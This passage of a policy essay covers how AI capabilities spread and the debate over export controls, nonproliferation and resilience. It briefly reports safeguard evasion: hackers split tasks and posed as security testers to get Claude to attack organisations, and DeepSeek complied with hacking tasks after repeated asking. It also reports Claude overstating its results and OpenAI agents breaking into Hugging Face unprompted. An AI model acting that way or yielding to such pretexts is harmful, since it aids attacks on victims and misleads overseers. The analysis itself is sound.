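| Stolen weights | A finished model | Chips to run it | No |
| Open-weight release | A finished model | Chips to run it | No |
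| Distillation | Examples for training a model | A model of its own, chips | Only from then on |
| Published methods and hired staff | Knowledge | Chips, data | No |
| Paid access | Use of a model | An account and money | Yes |

### Chips and rented computing

Smuggling mainly helps China, which has engineers and power stations but can't legally buy enough of the best chips. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. In the earlier example of a limit on training, a developer with 10,000 H100 chips would need almost eight years for the largest permitted run, while one with 140,000 would need about seven months. Smugglers sell to many buyers, so any one laboratory probably has far fewer than the total.

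A developer can also rent chips in another country. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four engineers had flown from Beijing to Malaysia with 80 terabytes of training data on hard drives in their suitcases. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there. The chips never entered China, but the engineers could take the finished model home on a drive.

Neither route is much use to a terrorist group, which would still need a team that could train a large model.

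### Models that leave the laboratory

In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights on the forum 4chan. This is the best-known leak of model weights, and it involved no foreign spies. Meta asked websites to remove the copies, but people kept sharing them.

LLaMA was well behind the best models of its time. Stealing the weights of a leading American model today would gain a thief much more than LLaMA offered, but the thief would need many chips to run the model for many users. Stolen weights are therefore most useful to a major power, which is also the most likely to succeed in stealing them. Smaller states and gangs could benefit later if the thief sold the model or guarded it badly.

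When a developer releases the weights openly, nobody has to steal them. According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), users can run an open-weight model privately, adapt it to their own work and rely on it not to change, and safety researchers can examine its weights. But the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. The developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can often undo that training. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got it to comply by asking a few more times.

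### Copying outputs, hiring people and paying for access

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy part of its ability. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models. These figures are Anthropic's own, and they don't show how much the Chinese models improved as a result.

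Distillation may copy some abilities better than others. British and American government testers tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The leading American models averaged about 76%, while Kimi K3 couldn't complete the hardest levels. The Decoder suggested that distillation might explain the gap. One possible reason is that American models refuse many requests for attack code, which leaves a rival with fewer examples to copy. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

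Knowledge also spreads through publications and people. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. DeepSeek published the training method for its R1 model in 2025, and developers elsewhere soon reproduced parts of it. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent later that year. Some transfers are illegal. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while he was building a business in China. These transfers mainly help organisations that can already train large models.

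The last route, paying for access to a model or using a free version, is open to almost anyone. The company keeps the weights, sees the requests and can close an account, but it has to notice the misuse first. In July 2026 University of Cambridge researchers reported that militants of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria, had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the militants used them for combat operations, explosive device design and propaganda. All of the companies forbid these uses. The report shows that the militants got around several companies' rules, but not whether the models improved their bombs.

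### How far behind open models are

By controlling its own model, a company can keep an ability out of others' hands only until a comparable open-weight model appears. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January. The scores behind this estimate are rough. In April, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the closed GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4, with overlapping margins of error.

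AISI based its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on tests of the hacking ability of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It gave the models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated company networks. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched American models four months older, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one five months older. On the simulated networks, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has fewer of these tests and can't tell whether a model got stuck because it lacked hacking skill or long-term planning ability.

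CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight hacking model when it came out, but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Open models could still trail closed ones by only a short time, because the closed models had just improved sharply. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and GLM-5.2 had caught up only with the closed models released before them. AISI warns that its results don't predict how soon open models will make the same jump.

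Open models' lag hasn't shrunk steadily either. Epoch AI put the average at around three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that by October 2026 the best open model, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind in hacking. At any of these lags, defenders have roughly half a year or less to repair their systems before attackers can run a comparable model in private.

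A private user may have to wait longer for a model small enough to run at home. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models that fit on consumer graphics chips lagged the best models by a year or less.

### What falling costs would mean

Even if nobody released or stole the best models, other developers could eventually train equivalents more cheaply. Suppose a system costs $1 billion to train today and the cost of the same ability falls by a factor of *r* each year. The cost would reach $1 million, a thousandth of the original, after log(1,000)/log(*r*) years. That is 6.3 years if the cost falls threefold each year, and 3.9 years if it falls sixfold.

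| Yearly fall in cost | Years to $100 million | Years to $1 million | Years to $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 3.3 | 10.0 | 16.6 |
| Threefold | 2.1 | 6.3 | 10.5 |
| Sixfold | 1.3 | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Tenfold | 1.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Many governments could afford an AI capability that cost $100 million, and a rich criminal group could afford one that cost $1 million. Nobody knows how fast such costs are falling. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that better methods had halved the computing needed for a given performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At those rates, better methods alone would cut the cost a thousandfold in 4 to 12 years, and cheaper chips would shorten that time.

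Past gains may also be a poor guide for small developers. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) attributes most of the improvement to changes that help much more in large training runs than in small ones. The price of a training run excludes salaries and failed experiments, so a group with only $1 million couldn't build the system in the example.

For most recipients, training costs matter less than open release. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy it for free, even if it cost a billion dollars to train. A criminal group that can download a close equivalent within months has no reason to wait six years and train its own. If developers stopped releasing their best models, training costs would matter more, because they would determine how long closed weights could keep an ability from spreading.

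Using a model is already cheap. An attempt at one of AISI's long simulated attacks cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude, though DeepSeek got less far on average.

### What states lack

Rival great powers need AI the least to do harm, because they already have weapons laboratories and professional hackers. AI mainly gives them more labour. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The hackers split the work into tasks that looked harmless and told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a security company.

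Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also overstated its results, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work. Anthropic could see the requests because the hackers were using its service, but it published few technical details that outsiders could check. The case is good evidence that AI can do much of a hacking team's work, but weaker evidence that it let the hackers reach targets they couldn't have reached before.

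North Korea has nuclear weapons and skilled hackers, who stole roughly $2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to the analysis company Chainalysis. It lacks advanced chips, legal access to most foreign markets and enough people who can pass as Western professionals. AI can help make up for the shortage of such people. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and do remote jobs at American companies, even though some seemed unable to write basic code or communicate professionally in English without it. Their wages help pay for the country's weapons. A new open-weight model could give such workers the same help, and no company could cut them off by closing their accounts.

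States in civil conflict often lack trained officials, reliable information and control of their own territory. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (August 2026) examined how AI could make such conflicts more dangerous for the rest of the world. A government that has lost its analysts and administrators may hand their work to AI systems, and might do so in a hurry, with nobody left to notice if a system behaved badly. Kempkey and colleagues call this their most speculative argument, and note that AI could improve oversight if it helped officials instead of replacing them.

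Their evidence that wars spread military technology is much stronger. Ukraine's Avengers system scans drone footage and flags about 12,000 Russian targets a week. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea share battlefield lessons, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to build drones in Russia. Those workers could bring home practical skills that nobody can download. Iran has used lessons from Ukraine in drones it later gave to the Houthis in Yemen and Hezbollah in Lebanon.

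Kempkey and colleagues test the common assumption that conflicts between great powers are a far more important source of catastrophe than smaller conflicts. They find the assumption poorly supported, but they don't estimate the danger of great-power war, so they can't compare the two. Most of their conclusions also depend on smaller states and armed groups getting very capable AI, and they don't forecast when that will happen.

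### What criminals and terrorists lack

Criminal groups want money and usually have access to stolen data and hacking tools, but good programmers are expensive. In August 2025 Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and to work out how much ransom to demand. In February 2026 Amazon reported that a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills had used commercial AI tools to break into more than 600 firewalls (devices that protect a network) in over 55 countries. AI had let one person or a small group attack as many networks as a larger team could. They still lacked the ability of an expert team, and mostly guessed weak passwords and moved on when a network was well protected.

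Mexican cartels' use of drones also shows how a capability can spread without AI. Cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021 and 233 in 2022, according to figures that Kempkey and colleagues cite. Cartel members later reportedly joined Ukraine's foreign legion to learn to fly combat drones. Kempkey and colleagues find that fighters have so far brought home their own skills rather than AI, though AI-guided drone swarms could one day spread the same way.

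Terrorist groups lack more of what they need than criminals do. To cause a catastrophe, they would need rare materials, a place to work, experience and enough discipline to keep a large plot secret. AI can help more with planning than a bomb-making manual can, because it answers follow-up questions and adapts its advice. A human expert can do that too, but each person who knows about a plot might report it. A commercial AI service might as well, so a terrorist who wanted secrecy would have reason to prefer an open-weight model.

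Kempkey and colleagues divide the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism into three parts: how often people attempt attacks, how often they succeed and how much damage successful attacks cause. They think future AI-assisted planning is likely to increase both attempts and the success rate, but they don't estimate by how much. They are less sure about the damage, because a planner still has to get materials, build the weapon and deliver it undetected. Several attackers and plotters used AI in 2025, including the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck in Las Vegas, but there is little evidence that AI made their attacks more effective.

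### Whether AI helps novices in the laboratory

Biological weapons are the most serious case in which AI could help attackers, because a contagious pathogen could kill far more people than a small group could with explosives. AI models already look like excellent advisers in written tests. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that, on a similar set of problems, experts averaged 22%, novices with AI scored 28% and the latest models alone scored 55–61%.

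*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. Some participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest problems. Those with AI were about four times as accurate. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

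The best evidence from a laboratory is less alarming. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to two groups. One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025, with some of their safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone and without instructions on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

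Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant. With so few successes in either group, the trial couldn't rule out a large effect. Its results are consistent with AI doing anything from cutting the completion rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6.

AI seemed to help with some of the work. In growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group got further at 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked. The researchers later combined the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.6. They hadn't originally planned this analysis, so it is better treated as a reason for another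 trial than as a finding.

Participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see how to do the physical work. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* reports that researchers from SecureBio and RAND who read the participants' conversations also found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. A better model can more easily stop giving wrong advice than give a beginner manual skill. Nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of the much stronger models of 2026.

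### Whether knowledge is what stops attackers

Sceptics argue that would-be attackers lack the will, the skill and the materials more than they lack knowledge. David Manheim, who founded a research group on long-term risks, told Transformer in *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that people should first ask why there is so little terrorism. Few people want to commit mass murder, and those who do rarely have the training to make a biological weapon. Groups that depend on local support also have reason to avoid indiscriminate killing.

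The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had the will to kill, plenty of money and trained scientists. In 1995 it released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo underground, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. It had also tried for years to use anthrax and botulinum toxin as weapons, and failed.

Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, adds that a weapon requires many steps to succeed in sequence. If there are seven steps and each has a 50% chance of working, the whole sequence works less than 1% of the time. The laboratory trial covered only part of such a sequence, used a virus simpler than influenza, and did not include delivery.

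Olvera concludes that help with a few steps would leave the overall chance of success extremely low. But by the same arithmetic, if AI improved three of the seven steps from 50% to 90%, that chance would rise from 0.8% to 4.6%. One group would still probably fail, but if 100 groups tried, the expected number of successes would rise from about one to between four and five. Olvera's conclusion therefore depends heavily on few people trying. Dario Amodei fears that there are many malicious people of average ability and that AI could give them the intelligence they lack, though nobody has a reliable count of such people.

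Even so, the sceptics have the stronger case on biology for now. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project by itself, obtained materials for one or released a pathogen. The evidence could change quickly, because the most reliable study tested models now well over a year old.

Their case is much weaker for cyberattacks, which need a computer and an internet connection but no rare materials or laboratory. An AI agent can also carry out the attack itself, so the attacker doesn't need manual skill. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had used security fixes for the Firefox browser to produce working attacks on six releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. Firefox's developers publish these fixes in its code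 before the updated browser reaches users. Anyone who compares the old code with the new can find the flaw, but turning it into an attack used to take an expert.

A lack of intent also protects less against cyberattacks than against biological attacks, because far more people want to steal money than to spread disease. OpenAI's agents even broke into Hugging Face when no person had chosen it as a target.

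Attackers still face other barriers. AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, and the attacker Amazon described gave up on well-protected systems. Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, and the victims of most cyberattacks can eventually restore their systems. But a hospital or a small town's water company may take months to install a security patch, and an AI model can turn that patch into an attack within days. An attack on either could kill people before anyone restored the system.

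## Controls on the spread of AI, and their effect on the rivalry

Governments and companies can try to slow the spread of a dangerous AI capability by restricting who buys or rents chips, guarding model weights, checking who their customers are, or giving the strongest models only to a few trusted users. American officials and companies have tried all of these. Some of the controls were meant to stop criminals and terrorists, some to hold back China, and several to do both.

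### Chip export controls

An export control requires a seller to get a licence before sending certain goods abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the licences for AI chips. It normally refuses applications under a "presumption of denial", but an application reviewed case by case has a realistic chance of approval. The government can therefore open or close a market by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled goods.

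BIS rates chips by total processing performance (TPP), a score that combines how many operations a chip can do each second with how precise those operations are. Nvidia's H100 and its successor, the H200, both score about 16,000. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) moved the H200 and similar chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review for buyers in China.

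The seller must show that the sale won't delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. If Americans had bought a million H200s, Chinese buyers could get up to 500,000, more than three times the median estimate of the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024. A change in licensing policy can therefore give China more chips than smuggling does, although Chinese companies have so far ordered few H200s.

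The controls have probably kept China short of computing power, but its best models are still within months of the American ones. This is possible because a country with few chips can still use many of them for one leading model, and its developers can learn from American models. The shortage may do more to limit how many customers Chinese developers serve and how many experiments they run. Nobody knows how far behind Chinese models would be without the controls.

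Enforcement has been uneven. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that several agencies wanted to put Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer, on a list of companies suspected of smuggling, according to UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell asked why the Commerce Department had not acted on a classified warning about the company in May. These are only suspicions, but the case shows that a control can fail because officials disagree about using it.

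### The November rule on rented chips

Since 2023, BIS had required a licence for Chinese-owned companies to receive advanced chips abroad, and it repeated this in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026). But these companies could still rent chips from data centres abroad without a licence, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

On 16 November 2026 BIS released a rule to close the gap. Unusually, the agency's announcement (BIS, 2026) credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

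A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies from China or another listed country. That is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At the rate used in the earlier treaty example, 750 H100s would take about two years to complete a training run the size of GPT-4's, and more than a century to complete one of 10²⁷ operations.

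The rule counts linked data centres together, so an operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips between them. The rule also applies to an operator that already has the chips and later starts renting them to Chinese companies. Operators that were serving such companies before the rule took effect have 90 days to get a licence, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The rule exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

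Sellers might prefer not to know who rents their chips. BIS therefore expects them to keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers and their owners, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). If the data centre won't provide this information, BIS presumes under the rule that the seller knows of a forbidden use. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that the rule also covers an intermediary that trains models for a Chinese company.

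The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil unless the recipient is an American company. BIS considers these countries likely places for diversion. A Chinese developer might still rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators, but these would be of little use for a large training run.

It's too early to measure the results. They will depend on how BIS uses its discretion, since it will review applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

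### Checking where chips are

Inspectors could check roughly where a chip is by timing its reply to a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs the number with a secret key and sends it back. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the number was sent must come from within 1,000 kilometres. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, couldn't reply to a server in Singapore that quickly.

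The check can prove that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply doesn't prove that it is far away, because the network may be busy. A chip that doesn't reply could be broken, switched off or smuggled. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional software to estimate a chip's location, but smugglers have no reason to install it.

A location check also does not show who is using a server, so the servers that the four Chinese engineers rented in Malaysia would have passed. Such checks can help enforce limits on shipments, but the November rule still depends on operators knowing their customers.

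Beijing has already objected to the idea of tracking chips' locations. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market, and cited calls by American lawmakers for location tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. A buyer will reasonably worry that a foreign company able to track a chip's location could also shut it down remotely.

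### Protecting weights and screening customers

Laboratories protect model weights by limiting which employees can access them, encrypting them, and requiring several people to approve unusual access. They can also limit how fast data can leave the servers, as Anthropic began doing in 2025. At one megabit per second, a thief would need about three months to copy a one-terabyte model instead of a couple of hours, giving security staff far more time to notice.

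The limit doesn't help much against an employee who can change it or an attacker who finds a way around it. A lack of reported thefts is also weak evidence that the protections work, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the theft may go unnoticed.

The Biden administration's rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export some unpublished model weights. The government never enforced it, and the November rule removed the requirement, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). American companies still have strong commercial reasons to guard their best models, but these don't necessarily justify the cost of protecting them against a major state.

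Customer screening works best when there are few customers and each buys a lot. A company that rents thousands of chips has to sign a contract, pay large bills and explain its needs, so the operator has a good chance of finding out who owns it. Screening chatbot users is harder, because someone who wants to ask about explosives needs only one cheap account. Screening can also miss very large operations, such as the distillation campaign that Anthropic reported, which got past the company's checks.

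### Restricted release

A company can also withhold a model from the public while letting defenders use it. Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of software flaws. The company gave access only to selected organisations, eventually about 200, through a programme called Project Glasswing, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). The programme was meant to let them repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

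OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely in September but gave only a small group of testers access to its full hacking abilities, Axios reported. The version for ordinary customers refuses advanced hacking requests. This approach lets the public use most of the model's abilities, but it depends on the safeguards working.

The head start may be short. Judging by its lag, the best open-weight model in October was about as good at hacking as the models of March and April, when Anthropic first restricted Mythos Preview, so the chosen organisations had perhaps half a year to make repairs. No good public count exists of how many flaws they fixed in that time, and small hospitals outside the programme had to wait for others to send them patches.

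The US government imposed its own restriction on 12 June, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards against hacking, and was offering Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards removed, to selected organisations. The order covered foreign nationals wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

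The government was apparently worried about a "jailbreak", a way to get past a model's safeguards. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow one, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. The company had called two days earlier for the government to have power to block dangerous models, so it was objecting to how officials had used that power. *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the company considered the order disproportionate.

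Nationality was a poor test of danger in this case. If a jailbreak gave users dangerous hacking abilities, an American criminal could use it as easily as a foreign one, while a British engineer who wanted to protect a hospital lost access. The order makes more sense if officials also wanted to keep the models from rival states, though a foreign spy could have got around it by using an American's account. Because Anthropic shut the models down for everyone, the episode shows how quickly a government can stop access, but not whether it can block only the people it wants to exclude.

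### The case for keeping capabilities from spreading

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make the most complete case for such controls in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They propose three kinds. Under compute security, governments would know where advanced chips are and keep them from dangerous buyers. Information security would protect model weights. AI security would make models refuse to help with attacks and make those refusals hard to remove. Each covers a gap in the others, since without information security, for example, a terrorist could steal a finished model and wouldn't need the chips to train one.

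In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner breaks down the reasoning behind this strategy:

1. AI is getting better at programming and scientific research.
2. At some point, it could make it much easier to attack essential services or create a biological weapon.
3. Enough people want to do this that some will try.
4. Society can't reliably stop them, and one success could kill thousands or millions of people.
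5. The only way to manage this danger is to keep such models from spreading.

Toner largely accepts the first four claims and rejects the fifth. Sceptics about biological terrorism would stop earlier, at the third.

The case for nonproliferation is strongest for AI that could help attackers make pathogens. A software company can fix a flaw and send the fix to millions of computers, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and manufacture. If one successful attack could kill millions of people, a control could be worthwhile even if it is very burdensome and only reduces the number of capable attackers.

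### Using the delay to prepare

Toner's main objection is that the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. If a certain model can help a beginner attack a power grid, controls must keep that ability from spreading even after models that have it can run on much smaller computers. Watching the leading developers is easier, because the cost of training the best model keeps rising and a government can look for the largest groups of chips.

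She compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more intrusive and less effective.

Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Governments and companies should use it to prepare. They could help power and water companies improve their security, build the best models into common defensive software, and plan for recovery after an attack. To guard against biological weapons, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, store protective equipment and develop vaccines that work against many viruses.

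She does think some delay is useful, such as companies keeping new models private for a while, and she wants better tests to give early warning of dangerous abilities. She admits that her approach could fail if progress is very fast or several new threats arrive together. She is much less confident that society could adapt to an AI system that its developers can't control, because people have no experience with that problem.

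*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues for reducing the harm from the AI capabilities that do spread. It argues that controls on development and access become less practical as the number of developers grows, and that they also block useful applications.

### Resilience and the power of the state

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single barrier. If a breakthrough made training much cheaper, society would suddenly be exposed. Resilience instead spreads defences across many organisations, so one failure does less harm.

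Kapoor and Narayanan's example is software that automatically searches programs for flaws. Such tools have been better than people at parts of this work for years, and anyone can download them. Defenders benefited greatly because they could test their own systems more thoroughly than an outsider could. This history is only partly reassuring, because the older tools found flaws, while an AI agent may also write the attack and carry it out. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect schools, hospitals and small government agencies to be at real risk.

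They also worry about the power that nonproliferation would give governments. To keep a capability from spreading after open-weight models catch up, officials would have to restrict those models, license new releases, and perhaps control what researchers publish. Governments could then use every new technology with dangerous uses to justify more controls like these. The US government once tried to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it, and that software later became the basis of secure online banking.

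Kapoor and Narayanan are most suspicious of government action that restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens people who aren't responsible for the danger, and bypasses normal democratic procedures. The June order fits this description well. Officials acted on a feared misuse, all of Anthropic's customers lost access, and there was no public process beforehand. The government had also put Anthropic on a supply-chain blacklist after the company refused to let the armed forces use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A government that can block models could use that power to punish a company as well as to protect the public.

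Their own approach needs Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of local organisations to improve their defences, and they admit the United States does this kind of thing badly. Ordering one company to withhold a model is much simpler, which is a reason to use controls. But it is a weak reason to rely on them, because the model will probably spread before a slow government has prepared.

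### Whether they disagree about aims

The two sides want much the same thing on misuse, and disagree mainly about how long controls can last. Suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital software, and hospitals need 12 months to fix them. Without controls, criminals would get a similar model after six months. The table, which uses invented numbers, shows how many months hospitals would be exposed.

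| When hospitals begin | Spreads after 6 months | Spreads after 9 months | Spreads after 12 months | Never spreads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once, with 12 months of work | 6 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| At once, with 24 months of work | 18 | 15 | 12 | 0 |
| Only after it spreads, with 12 months of work | 12 | 12 | 12 | 0 |

If hospitals start preparing at once, a control that adds three months cuts their exposure from six months to three, but if they wait, the control only postpones the same danger. Preparation would be unnecessary only if the control held forever, which Toner thinks Hendrycks and colleagues are counting on. When she presses other supporters of nonproliferation, she has found that many want a delay of a year or two, so their practical advice differs little from hers.

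Kapoor and Narayanan would object to the power a licensing system gave officials even if it could keep dangerous models from spreading for 20 years. Better evidence about how quickly models spread therefore wouldn't settle the disagreement with them.

Toner's distinction also implies that chip controls work best against a rival great power and worst against terrorists. They can limit who builds the largest training clusters, which contain hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop someone from running a model on eight chips in a basement. This weakness against terrorists is awkward for relations with China, because keeping dangerous AI from terrorists is the aim the two governments are most likely to share.

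### One control with two targets

The November rule, for example, mainly affects Chinese AI companies, although its list of restricted countries also includes North Korea and Iran, which makes it look like a measure against dangerous states in general. Its threshold is 750 rented advanced chips. Very few North Korean companies rent that many, and a terrorist group could run a stolen model on 16. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule for keeping chips from "our foremost enemy" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

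American policy towards Chinese buyers has changed repeatedly:

| Date | American decision | Effect on China's access |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Restricts the most advanced AI chips | Tighter |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the weaker H20 | Tighter |
| July 2025 | Promises to license the H20 again | Looser |
| January 2026 | Reviews H200 sales case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Tighter |

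Controls on other countries have changed in similar ways. The Commerce Department announced in July 2026 that it was easing controls for the United Arab Emirates, according to BIS's *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*. The November rule then added a licence requirement for the Emirates, with an exception for approved organisations.

Some of the changes reflect a disagreement between officials who want China to depend on American chips and others who want to deny it the chips. But alternating between the two policies gives up much of the benefit of each. China keeps the computing power it gets when Washington allows sales, and Chinese companies learn that they need their own supply when Washington stops them. In May 2025 the US government also warned companies that using certain Huawei chips could violate American controls, according to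 Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. Beijing could easily conclude that the aim was to limit China's AI whatever chips it used.

Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) finds that Washington increasingly uses export controls as a tool of foreign policy rather than mainly to address security concerns. If Washington will trade away a control for a better deal on something else, other countries have less reason to believe that the control protects everyone from a catastrophe.

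China can respond with controls of its own. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half-owned by those already on its lists. Ten days later China announced broad controls on rare earths, and by the end of October each government had agreed to suspend its measure for a year. This made China's threat of countermeasures in November 2026 credible. A rule that does almost nothing against terrorists may therefore lead China to withhold materials that American companies need for chips and data centres.

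### Why nonproliferation needs China

Chinese open-weight models are the main reason the US government can't slow the spread of AI on its own. It can order Anthropic to withhold a model, but not Z.ai or Moonshot AI. If a Chinese company releases an open-weight equivalent six months later, criminals get the capability anyway.

American restrictions may also make Chinese models more attractive. After June, a foreign bank that had built its security around Fable 5 knew that Washington could cut it off overnight. A downloaded open-weight model would not carry that risk, so Chinese companies can gain customers by publishing open-weight models, which are the hardest kind to control.

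Supporters of strict chip controls can reasonably reply that if a shortage of chips keeps Chinese developers seven months behind instead of three, it also delays their open-weight models by four months. The controls would then give defenders everywhere four more months, even if that wasn't the purpose. The earlier table shows that this could matter a great deal, provided that defenders use the time.

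But Chinese cooperation could produce a longer delay. If China's leading developers agreed to withhold the weights of their most dangerous models for a year, defenders would gain more than from those four months. The choice depends on how much the chip controls slow Chinese developers, and on whether Beijing would restrain them if Washington relaxed the controls. There is little public evidence on either question.

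### A control both governments could accept

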